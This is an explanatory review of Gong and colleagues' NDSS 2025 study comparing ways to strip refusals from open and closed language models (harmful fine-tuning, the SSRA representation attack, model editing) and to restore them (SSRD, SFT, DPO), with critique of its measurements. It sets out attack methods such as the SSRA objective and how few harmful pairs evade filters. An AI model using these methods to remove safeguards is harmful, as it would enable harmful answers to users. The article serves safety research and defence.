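# Removing and restoring refusals in language models: the SSRA attack and SSRD defense of Yichen Gong and colleagues

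## What did Gong and colleagues set out to measure?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse harmful requests. This training, usually called safety alignment, does not erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Gong, Ran and colleagues compared several ways of undoing safety alignment, and several defenses, on the same models and test questions. They presented their paper, *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, in February 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a computer security conference. Two of the methods are their own: SSRA, an attack that needs no harmful example answers, and SSRD, a way of restoring refusals to a model that has lost them. "Safety misalignment" in the title refers only to the breaking of safety alignment, not to a model pursuing goals of its own.

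Five of the six authors worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the sixth, Xinlei He, worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). Yichen Gong, the first author, finished a doctorate at Tsinghua in June 2025. Gong's earlier work includes FigStep, a method that gets harmful requests past image-reading models by putting their text into a picture. Since March 2026, Gong has worked on AI agents at the company LiblibAI.

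### Refusals and how they come undone

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine what text it produces. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each example pairs an instruction with a desired answer, and the training adjusts the parameters so that the desired answers become more probable. Formally, it minimizes

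L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(Rᵢ | Iᵢ),

where θ stands for the parameters, Iᵢ for an instruction and Rᵢ for its answer. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are good ones. Harmful questions paired with polite refusals teach a model to refuse, and the same questions paired with full answers teach it to comply.

Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and change its parameters. Gong and colleagues call these models "open-source". The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and offers the model as a service. Some of these services let customers upload examples for fine-tuning, and the developer runs the training.

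A jailbreak instead leaves the parameters alone and disguises the request, for instance with a role-play story or an odd encoding, so that the model fails to refuse. The user has to disguise each request, and the disguise can make the answer worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that its makers had trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A model with altered parameters answers the undisguised request, which is why Gong and colleagues consider misalignment the greater risk.

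Researchers had known since 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write questions that OpenAI's rules forbid it to answer, and an older OpenAI model to answer them. They then fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organizations on 100 of these pairs, which took about one hour on one graphics processor. Llama-2-7B-chat's violation rate rose from 0% to 98.5% on 200 new questions from three categories that the training pairs had not covered. Its average score on six ordinary ability tests barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.3.

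Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same 100 pairs and got a smaller effect. By their test, the model gave harmful answers to about 61% of harmful questions when they trained all its parameters, and to about 75% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The two teams' results don't contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues counted failures to refuse and checked the answers by hand, while Gong's team used different questions, different training settings and a program that looks for harmful content. Gong's team did the new study because of differences like these. Each group had tested its attack in its own way, so nobody could rank the attacks.

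In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The rival had one try per question, while the new method had 392, from which an automatic scorer picked the best. Gong and colleagues avoid this mismatch by counting one answer per question from each model they test.

Gong and colleagues asked four questions. Are models with different kinds of safety training generally vulnerable to these attacks? Which attack is the strongest? What factors, such as the choice of training data, affect how well an attack works? Which defense works best when the weights are public, and which works best when the developer withholds them?

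### What attacker and defender can do

The attacker in the study wants a model that follows harmful instructions directly and still performs well on ordinary tasks. Training such a model from scratch would take a lot of data and computing power, so the attacker starts from someone else's safety-aligned model and tries to remove its refusals with much less of both. The defender is the developer of the aligned model.

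If the weights are public, the attacker has every option, including fine-tuning with any data and settings, SSRA, and model editing, which rewrites particular stored associations without general retraining. The attacker can also delete or replace the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. The defender can act only before release, after which the developer has "lost control", according to Gong and colleagues' conference slides. Before then, the defender can filter harmful text out of the original training data or "detoxify" the finished model by editing or unlearning harmful knowledge.

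With a closed model, the attacker cannot access the system prompt or the parameters and can only send examples to the fine-tuning service, without choosing the training algorithm. The developer can screen those examples, monitor the resulting model, filter its answers and retrain it. The paper's new attack and new defense apply to different settings. SSRA applies to open models because it needs direct access to the model's internals. SSRD applies only to closed models, since the defender must still control the model after the attack.

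### The test

Gong and colleagues chose three open-weight models of about seven billion parameters each. Meta used both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model, to make Llama-2-7B-chat safe. Beaver-7B's safety training used only RLHF, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's used only SFT. The three models are a weak basis for comparing kinds of safety training because they also differ in developer and training data. In a shorter second round, the researchers added Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B.

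The harmful questions come from StrongREJECT, a test set that Souly and colleagues built. They kept only questions that leading companies' models refused and that have checkable answers. A person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, so the set measures willingness to answer and gives little evidence of whether a model could help with something hard to find out. Gong and colleagues count 346 questions in the set (the published version has 313) and used a selection of 50, balanced by category, for nearly all their experiments.

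An automatic judge then labels each answer harmful or not. The judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on labels from GPT-4 for *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing attacks and refusals. It agrees with human labels about as often as GPT-4 does. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of questions that receive an answer judged harmful. The term is also used for the original models, which have not been attacked.

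Utility, abbreviated ACC, is the average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC Easy (elementary science). Gong and colleagues used a tenth of each to save computing time. Guessing alone would score roughly 33%. Because all three benchmarks have fixed answer options, a model could write worse long answers without its ACC falling.

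The original models started from very different places:

| Model | ASR, 50 questions, automatic judge | ASR, 50 questions, human judges | ASR, 346 questions, automatic judge | ACC | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Beaver | 40.0 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral | 64.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 70.9 |

Mistral answered most of the harmful questions before any attack, partly because Gong and colleagues removed the system prompt for these measurements. With its default prompt, Mistral's ASR was about 7 points lower. Mistral still had few refusals to remove, which left any attack little room to show an effect. Llama is the only one of the three models with nearly all its refusals intact, so an attack has the most room to show an effect there.

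### The misalignment score

The last column combines harmfulness and utility in one number, on the pattern of an economist's formula for output from labor and capital:

misalignment score = ASR^0.3 × ACC^0.7.

For the original Llama, the score is 2.0^0.3 × 68.5^0.7, or about 1.23 × 19.3, which is 23.7. The attacker wants a high score, which means the model answers harmful questions and has kept its abilities.

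The misalignment score is too sensitive to single answers when ASR is near zero. Llama's ASR of 2.0 is one harmful answer in 50. Had it refused that question too, its ASR and score would both have been 0, so that one answer adds almost 24 points. A second harmful answer would have added only 5.5 more, and around an ASR of 80% one further answer adds about half a point. This distorts some of the published results. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama three times with a light method called prompt-tuning, and the average ASR was 0.7 points below the original. That corresponds to one harmful answer in each of two runs and none in the third. Yet the misalignment score fell by 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.6. It is safer to read ASR and ACC separately, especially for defenses that return Llama to its original behavior.

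### How exact are the success rates?

With 50 questions, each counts for 2 percentage points. If a model's true rate is 80%, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, so a measured rate could easily be off by 10 points. Llama's single harmful answer is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, though a rate that high is unlikely given the 1.2% measured on the longer test. Souly and colleagues warn that even their 313 questions are too few to measure a model's robustness definitively.

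Gong and colleagues ran each attack three times and report the spread of the results. The spread reflects chance in the training and answering, but not in the choice of questions, because all three runs used the same 50. A result such as "86.0 ± 3.5" is therefore less exact than it looks as an estimate for harmful questions in general. Using the same questions does make it easier to compare two attacks on one model, since an unusually easy set helps both, but gaps of a few points are still not enough to rank one above the other. They tested the original models only once.

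Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They put 1,900 questions to their models and took a majority vote of three automatic judges, which reached 0.84 agreement with human labels on a sample. With that many questions, a rate of 80% would have a sampling error of about 0.9 points.

Testing more questions would not correct a judge's mistakes, and the table shows the largest gap between human and automated counts for Mistral. On the same 50 questions, human judges found 38 harmful answers and the automated HarmBench judge found 32. The counts differed by two for Beaver and matched for Llama. Souly and colleagues separately compared the HarmBench judge with human ratings of 1,361 answers and found almost no average bias. But an average over many models and jailbreaks can hide an error on one model, which seems the most likely explanation for Mistral's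 result.

The effect on comparisons is simple to work out. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions. They wrote about jailbreak prompts and left attacks on weights aside, but the arithmetic holds for any judge.

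The judge's errors matter most when a result is a difference between two rates. If the judge misses harmful answers from the original Mistral but catches them once fine-tuning has made the answers blunter, part of the measured increase comes from the judge. The human check covers only the three original models, so the size of this error after an attack is unknown. It affects Llama's results much less, because a rise from 2% to around 80% is far larger than any error in the table.

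## How does the attack remove refusals without harmful answers?

SSRA, the Self-Supervised Representation Attack, needs harmful questions but not harmful answers. Gong and colleagues took the questions from SafeBench, a set of 500 that GPT-4 wrote for the FigStep study, and kept those that the model under attack treated as harmful. They also had GPT-4 write 250 everyday questions, such as one about the capital of France. The attack is "self-supervised" because its training targets come from the model's own internal numbers, so nobody has to write or label answers to either set of questions.

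Not needing harmful answers saves the attacker a step, because someone has to produce them for SFT and a well-aligned model will refuse to write them. One set of 100 pairs in the comparison, for example, has answers from Alpaca, a model without safety training.

### Harmful and ordinary questions inside the model

A language model turns each token of a question (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and recomputes that vector at every layer. SSRA works on the final layer's vector for the last token, called the question's "representation". The attack's premise is that harmful and ordinary questions have representations in different regions. In their conference slides, Gong and colleagues call these regions "linearly separable", meaning a flat boundary can divide them, as a straight line can divide two groups of dots on paper.

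The better evidence for this comes from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. They trained a simple classifier on 140 harmful and 140 safe instructions. It estimates the probability that a vector e belongs to a harmful instruction as

P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b),

where training sets w and b, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, two models with safety training, the classifier was right on more than 95% of new instructions from about the tenth layer onwards, and on more than 98% at the last layers. On Alpaca it did much worse. A classifier could in principle separate the two groups by subject matter alone, since questions about weapons and questions about cooking use different words, but then it should have done about as well on Alpaca. The gap suggests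 that safety training sharpens the boundary.

To test whether the boundary affects behavior, Xu and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-7B-chat's vectors across it while the model was running. Human judges rated the model's answers relevant for 96% of 50 StrongREJECT questions and useful for 90%. SSRA builds a similar shift into the parameters, so the model needs no intervention afterwards.

The other work behind the premise, *FigStep* (2023), offers weaker support. It projected the final-layer vectors of harmless and prohibited questions onto a plane for three models that read both text and images. When the questions were typed, the two kinds formed separate groups in two of the models but not in the third, CogVLM, which often failed to understand typed questions.

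### The two-part objective

SSRA adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of two terms:

L = L_mis + λ · L_ut

L_mis = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(hᵢ, oⱼ)

L_ut = (1/m) Σⱼ d(o′ⱼ, oⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the current representation of the i-th of n harmful questions. For the j-th of m ordinary questions, oⱼ is the representation in the original model and o′ⱼ is the current one. The function d measures distance. The misalignment term, L_mis, is the average distance between the current representations of harmful questions and the original representations of ordinary questions, over all pairs. The utility term, L_ut, is the average distance between each ordinary question's current and original representations, and λ is the weight on this term.

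An invented example with two coordinates shows where the first term leads. Put two ordinary questions at (0,0) and (2,0) and a harmful one at (1,4). The squared distance from the harmful point to each ordinary point is 1² + 4² = 17, so the mean is also 17. The centre of the ordinary points is (1,0), and the squared distance from the harmful point to that centre is 16. The remaining 1 is the ordinary points' own mean squared distance from their centre, which no movement of the harmful point can change. The same split holds for any number of points and coordinates:

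mean of |h − oⱼ|² = |h − ō|² + constant,

where ō is the centre of the ordinary points. Training thus moves every harmful question towards the average ordinary question. It does not look for an ordinary question on a similar subject.

The misalignment term would be just as small if the model sent every question to (1,0), including ordinary ones. The model would then lose the differences between ordinary questions at this point in the network, and its answers would probably get worse. The utility term penalizes this. It equals 1 if both ordinary questions move to (1,0) and 0 if both stay in their original places.

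Gong and colleagues also tried a second distance measure, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. In the example, this distance is 1 + 4 = 5 to each ordinary point, and the mean distance falls to its minimum of 1 anywhere on the line between the two points. With this measure, the target is the median of the ordinary questions in each coordinate instead of their average.

Moving one vector can change a whole answer because a model writes one token at a time and computes the first token from the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt. If that vector resembles those of ordinary questions, the answer will probably open like an ordinary answer. Refusals typically appear in the first few tokens, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), so a model that opens this way has passed the point where it would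 usually refuse. It can still use the text of the question to write the rest of the answer.

### Results

SSRA raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat from 2% to 78.7%. With absolute differences as the distance, the rate reached 83.3%, while utility fell only from 68.5 to 67.4. On the three models of the second round, the attack raised the rate from 2% to about 83% for Llama-2-13B, from 6% to 68% for Llama-3-8B, and from 30% to about 69% for Qwen-2-7B. None of the three lost more than two points of utility.

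The two figures for Llama-2-7B are the highest rates Gong and colleagues found after trying 24 combinations of the numbers of harmful and ordinary questions for each distance measure. They tested all the combinations on the same 50 questions, so the highest rates are probably partly due to luck. If ten combinations were equally good and each three-run average varied by two or three points by chance, the best of the ten would come out roughly three to five points too high. The highest rate is a fair description of the threat, because an attacker can also try many settings, but it is a poor estimate of what one attempt would achieve.

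To test whether the utility term is necessary, Gong and colleagues set its weight to zero. Refusals still disappeared, but Llama and Beaver lost more utility than they had with the term. Gong and colleagues report no extra loss for Mistral. They also changed other training settings for this test, so the missing term may not account for the whole difference.

### Comparison with other attacks

The second round allows the most direct comparison because Gong and colleagues report results for all four kinds of attack on each model. The table gives the attack success rate, with utility in brackets.

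| Attack | Uses harmful answers | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 (70.0) | 6.0 (72.1) | 30.0 (72.4) |
| System prompt change | No | 0.0 (63.5) | 17.3 (70.7) | 25.3 (70.4) |
| SFT | Yes | 89.3 (70.7) | 86.0 (69.9) | 80.0 (72.7) |
| SSRA | No | 82.7 (69.7) | 68.0 (70.1) | 69.3 (72.6) |
| Model editing | Yes | 64.7 (68.1) | 54.7 (71.9) | 74.0 (74.8) |

SFT did better than SSRA on all three models, as it did on Llama-2-7B. Most of these gaps are small for a test with 50 questions, but the 18-point gap on Llama-3-8B is hard to explain by chance. Harmful answers do seem to help an attacker who has them.

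Changing the system prompt was the weakest attack overall. Llama-2-7B refused all 50 questions under its default prompt and under each of three prompts that other researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. But one of the three prompts raised Mistral's rate from 64% to 90%, nearly as high as the 94.7% from full fine-tuning. This contradicts the conclusion in Gong and colleagues' slides that malicious system prompts cannot cause misalignment. A prompt can apparently be enough to cause misalignment when a model has few refusals to begin with.

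Model editing also needs harmful answers, or at least their opening words, which it writes into the model in place of the original refusals. In the first round it worked on Llama but failed on Beaver and Mistral, and it often reduced utility, so it is listed as ineffective in the slides. In the second round its success rate was above 50% on all three models, and on Qwen it beat SSRA by about five points, which is within the noise. Gong and colleagues report a misalignment score gain of 39.1 for editing Qwen, but this must be an error, because the success rate and utility printed beside it give a gain of about 19.

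### How much is new?

SSRA adds little to what an attacker could already do. Ten question-answer pairs from the set with Alpaca's answers were enough to bring Llama-2-7B to 90.7% with LoRA, and utility fell by 0.9 points. An attacker with access to the weights can easily find or write ten such pairs.

The result depends on which ten pairs are used. Ten from Yang and colleagues' set brought the same model only to 8%, probably because Llama already answered many of those questions before the attack, so training on them did little to undo its refusals. With ten pairs from that set whose questions all three models had refused, the average rose to about 49%, though the three runs differed widely.

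Some earlier attacks also used no harmful answers. Gong and colleagues' comparison includes one by Xiangyu Qi and others, which uses ten harmless pairs to train a model to obey its user unconditionally. It took Llama to 54.7% in the best case that kept its utility intact, but made Beaver safer in most tests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, showed that removing refusals may not even require fine-tuning. They subtracted a model's average internal vector on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this "refusal direction" from the model's computations largely stopped refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

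SSRA's objective is closely related to that result. With squared distances, training moves each harmful question towards the centre of the ordinary ones, so the average movement is from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the ordinary group. This is the same difference between averages, taken at the final layer, and SSRA trains the parameters to shrink it. Both methods support the idea that refusals depend on a fairly simple feature shared by many kinds of harmful request. One of Gong and colleagues' SFT experiments also supports it. After they fine-tuned Llama on ten pairs about hate speech alone, its attack success rate on other topics rose by 68 points.

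The attack is more valuable as evidence of what safety alignment leaves in place. After SFT on harmful answers, a model may have learned some of its new answers from the training examples. SSRA's training data contain no answers, so any harmful content the model produces afterwards must come from its earlier training.

Later work needed even less data. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, removed a model's safety alignment with a single harmful prompt and no prepared answer. According to Microsoft (2026), the model being trained writes several answers, and a second model rates them to guide the training. The training therefore still uses harmful answers, but the attacker doesn't have to supply them.

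Fine-tuning can remove refusals even without harmful questions. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on 1,000 harmless question-answer pairs, after altering the form of the answers but not their substance. On one test set, a judge rated 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses safe before the fine-tuning and 34% after it. Fine-tuning on the same pairs without the alteration lowered the share only to 88%. Three closed models also became less safe when Guo's team fine-tuned them on a larger set of harmless pairs through their developers' services. Some models became less capable as well. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss became much worse at writing database queries, while Google's Gemma-2 models hardly changed. SSRA appears to preserve abilities better, although its utility tests included no writing task.

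### Does the model stop recognizing harm?

Gong and colleagues describe the misalignment term as changing the model's "understanding" of harmful instructions, but their experiments do not establish that. The model tended to refuse the harmful questions in the training set and would answer the ordinary ones, so a difference between the two groups could encode that a question is harmful, that the model is about to refuse it, or some mixture.

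Newer research suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. Pushing a model's vectors along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgment of harm. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal assessment of how harmful they were. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. If so, SSRA may leave a model's recognition of harm largely intact and break its link to refusal.

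A finding by Kuo and colleagues further complicates the premise. They removed the refusal direction from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its vectors for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before the altered model began to answer, the two groups were still clearly separate, so separate regions are not enough to produce refusals. After it had written 128 tokens, the vectors of the harmful prompts it answered had shifted towards the harmless group. It refused every harmful prompt whose vector had stayed apart, but also several whose vectors had shifted.

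The observation comes from one small model and a two-dimensional picture of vectors with many more dimensions. By the 128th token, a vector also reflects what the model has just written, so the shift could be a result of complying rather than its cause. SSRA would allow a cleaner test, because even with the best settings, Llama gave no harmful answer to about one question in six. If the representations of those questions had moved as far as the rest before the model began to answer, something other than their position must have kept the refusals in place. Gong and colleagues report only success rates and utility, not where the representations ended up.

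## Can a company restore a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe?

A company that keeps its model's weights can screen a customer's training examples before fine-tuning and repair the model afterwards. Gong and colleagues tested both defenses.

### Screening the training examples

Gong and colleagues tested four programs that classify text as safe or harmful: OpenAI's Moderation API, Meta's LlamaGuard and LlamaGuard-3, and GPTFuzz, a small classifier from jailbreak research. They ran each program on online comments like those in pre-training data, users' requests, and models' answers. The programs usually recognized more than 90% of the safe samples but did much worse on the harmful ones. The Moderation API detected harmful comments well but was much weaker on requests and answers, which make up fine-tuning examples. GPTFuzz did well only on answers, and both versions of LlamaGuard did poorly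 on all three kinds of text.

Gong's team fine-tuned Llama on ten harmful question-answer pairs that both the Moderation API and LlamaGuard had passed, and the attack success rate still rose from 2% to 65%. Ten unscreened pairs from the same set had raised it to 90.7%, so the filters may have removed some of the most damaging examples.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *Shadow Alignment*, got a similar result in a larger test. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, they ran five filters on 1,500 harmful questions. The best filter, GPT-4o, caught 1,108, and the Moderation API caught 602. The researchers then mixed the 392 questions that GPT-4o had missed, with their harmful answers, into about 77,600 harmless examples of database queries, so the harmful pairs made up half a percent of the mixture. Google's Gemma 2B answered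 4.5% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on the database examples alone, and 46.6% after fine-tuning on the mixture. For Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from 0% to 27.6%.

These filters date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may catch more. But a filter for harmful content cannot stop harmless training data from weakening refusals, as happened to three closed models in Guo and colleagues' tests.

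### How SSRD works

SSRD, the Self-Supervised Representation Defense, reverses the idea behind SSRA. Where SSRA moves the representations of harmful questions towards those of ordinary ones, SSRD moves them back to where the original model had them. The company runs 50 harmful questions through the original model and records each question's final-layer representation. It then trains the fine-tuned model to minimize

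L = (1/n) Σᵢ d(hᵢ, kᵢ),

where n is the number of questions, hᵢ is the current representation of the i-th question, and kᵢ is its representation in the original model. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

Suppose the original model placed two harmful questions at (1,4) and (3,5), and fine-tuning moved them to (1,1) and (2,1). The distances are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the loss is their average, 4. It reaches zero only when each question is back at its original point. Because each question has its own target, the loss does not reward moving them all to the same point. But SSRD, unlike SSRA, has no utility term to protect ordinary questions, so only experiments can show whether the model's abilities survive.

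SSRD doesn't require anyone to write answers. Gong and colleagues estimate that repairing Llama and testing it again takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

A company that catches a malicious customer can withdraw the fine-tuned model, so Gong's team recommends SSRD mainly for customers whose training data accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Going back to the original model would be safe, but these customers would lose the training they had paid for.

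### Repair after harmful fine-tuning

To test SSRD, Gong and colleagues first attacked each of their three main models in four ways, training all the parameters or using LoRA, on either 100 or ten of the pairs with Alpaca's answers. They then repaired each model with SSRD and, separately, with ordinary SFT on 1,000 instructions paired with safe answers from a public dataset. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

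| Model (original rate) | Attack | After attack | After SFT repair | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (2) | All parameters, 100 pairs | 86.0 | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama (2) | All parameters, 10 pairs | 42.0 | 66.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama (2) | LoRA, 100 pairs | 86.0 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama (2) | LoRA, 10 pairs | 90.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Beaver (40) | All parameters, 100 pairs | 90.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Beaver (40) | All parameters, 10 pairs | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.3 |
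| Beaver (40) | LoRA, 100 pairs | 90.0 | 40.0 | 38.7 |
| Beaver (40) | LoRA, 10 pairs | 80.0 | 55.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral (64) | All parameters, 100 pairs | 96.0 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Mistral (64) | All parameters, 10 pairs | 92.0 | 75.3 | 81.3 |
| Mistral (64) | LoRA, 100 pairs | 92.0 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| Mistral (64) | LoRA, 10 pairs | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

In the best case, SSRD lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 0% and left utility 2.9 points below the original model's. The hardest case for Llama was LoRA training on 100 harmful pairs, where SSRD left the rate at 26% and utility 6 points below the original. The number of pairs cannot fully explain this result, because SSRD lowered the rate to 6% after full training on the same 100 pairs.

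Mistral barely recovered under SSRD, and SFT did better in all four cases. Gong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weak safety training. SSRD uses the original model as its target, so it can only restore refusals the original gave. But SSRD did not restore Mistral even to its original 64%. The researchers also used gentler repair training for Mistral than for the other two models, which may account for part of the shortfall.

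A repaired model can refuse more than the original did. After the two attacks with ten pairs, SSRD brought the rate at which Beaver answered harmful questions to 21% and 23%, about half its original rate. The repair used only questions that the model under attack had treated as harmful, so the targets probably all lay in the region where the model refuses, and training may have pulled similar questions there too. Yang, Tao and colleagues saw something similar with their own repair. In the repaired Gemma, the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts were more alike than in the original (similarity 0.97, up from 0.81), and the model refused some harmful questions that the original had answered.

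If harmful questions can drift into the refusal region, harmless ones might drift there too. Gong's team did not measure how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests, and their utility score would probably not reflect such refusals.

In the second round, SSRD cut the share of harmful questions answered from 90% to 4.7% for Llama-2-13B, from 86% to 6% for Llama-3-8B, and from 82% to 27.3% for Qwen-2-7B. Each result is within three points of the original model's rate, and the repair hardly changed utility. Qwen originally answered 30% of the harmful questions, so SSRD can restore a model's original refusals even when they were not near-perfect. However, all three attacks used only ten pairs, and the list of settings gives 80 repair questions for Qwen instead of 50.

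### Repair after harmless fine-tuning

In the test closest to SSRD's intended use, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training all of Llama's parameters raised its score from 23.1 to 28.7 and its attack success rate from 2% to 10%. SSRD brought the attack success rate back to 2%, and Llama kept most of its gain in mathematics, scoring 28.2. GSM8K requires written solutions, so the result also suggests that SSRD does not damage the model's writing in general.

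Fine-tuning made Llama only slightly less safe in this test. It gave four more harmful answers than before, which could partly be chance. Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose more, from 64% to 90%, and SSRD reduced it only to 83%. When the researchers trained Mistral with LoRA instead, SSRD raised the rate from 80% to 86%.

SFT repair lowered Mistral's rate to about 75% in both cases, but it also undid the gains from the customer's training. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 48.5 after full training to 22.7 after the SFT repair, below the 41.5 it had started with. Neither option was therefore good for a company with a weakly aligned model.

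### Is SSRD the most effective repair?

Gong and colleagues conclude that SSRD is the most effective defense for closed models. It clearly beat SFT on Llama and, in most tests, on Beaver, but the SFT baseline looks weak. Before the SFT repair, Llama's rate was 10% after either kind of mathematics training and between 42% and 90% after the attacks. After the repair, it was between 61% and 67% in all six cases. Training on "safe" answers therefore made Llama much less safe in three of them. The rate after the repair hardly depended on the rate before it, so the repair data or the training method probably determined the result. Perhaps many of the safe answers were harmless replies instead of refusals, and training on them taught Llama to answer.

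Li, Si and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that such training can also go wrong when the safe answers differ too much from the model's own way of writing. They fine-tuned four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The training set, SafeChain, pairs about 50,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. On one test the share of harmful answers fell below 10% for three of the models, but all four lost between 13 and 25 points on GSM8K.

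A better baseline might have been direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods as repairs for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and found DPO the strongest overall. For a question x with a safe answer y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, its loss is

L = −log sigmoid( β · [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

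where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before the repair began, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one. Zhang's team thinks that SFT ties the model too closely to the wording of the safe answers, while a preference between two answers carries over better to new questions.

DPO has drawbacks too. It reduced Llama 3.1's general abilities, it needs harmful answers as well as safe ones, and it was not the best repair after attacks with LoRA or QLoRA, a memory-saving variant. Gong and colleagues used LoRA as one of their two attack methods, so DPO might not have beaten SSRD in their test. Zhang and colleagues describe SSRD but did not test it. They found that three of the other repair methods made Gemma 2 less safe when earlier attacks had failed to make it unsafe, much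 as SFT did to Llama after the mathematics training. It therefore seems wise to check whether a fine-tuned model needs repair before repairing it.

Gong and colleagues report no test of SSRD on models that they had attacked with SSRA. This gap matters little for a closed service, whose customers cannot run SSRA. None of the tests includes an attacker who expects the repair, which is a more serious gap. SSRD corrects the vector from which the model computes the first token of its answer. If fine-tuning mainly changed how an answer continues after its opening words, it might leave that vector almost intact, and SSRD would have little to correct.

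### Repeated attacks

A customer can attack a repaired model again. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds, each time fine-tuning with LoRA on the same ten harmful pairs and then applying SSRD. The attack became weaker each round. SSRD kept restoring Llama and Beaver, mostly without loss of utility, but did not keep restoring Mistral. The weakening may partly come from reusing the same ten pairs, and a real attacker could switch to new ones after each repair.

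Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds of attack and repair on Llama 3.1 and found that repairs also become less effective. They used ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference between answers, for both the attacks and the repairs. Over the rounds, the share of unsafe answers after each attack fell, but the share after each repair rose, and general abilities declined modestly. The same happened when they repaired the model using the attack's data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. They attribute this to each round adding changes on top of the earlier ones without removing them.

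SSRD might hold up better because it uses the same recorded vectors as targets in every round. Three rounds on 50 test questions are too few to confirm this.

### Later repairs inside the model

SSRD probably works because fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing whatever produces them, since fifty questions could hardly teach a model to refuse from scratch. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, looked for signs of this in six models. They measured how likely each model was to produce a set of harmful texts before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The two measurements had a correlation above 0.99 for four models and about 0.8 for the other two, but never above 0.55 on ordinary text. This evidence is indirect, since the order of harmful texts from most to least likely could stay the same even if the model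 answered more harmful requests. Li and colleagues intervened more directly by removing the parts of two reasoning models that were most active in reasoning but not in safe answers. The models then began to refuse harmful requests again. Removing parts at random had no such effect.

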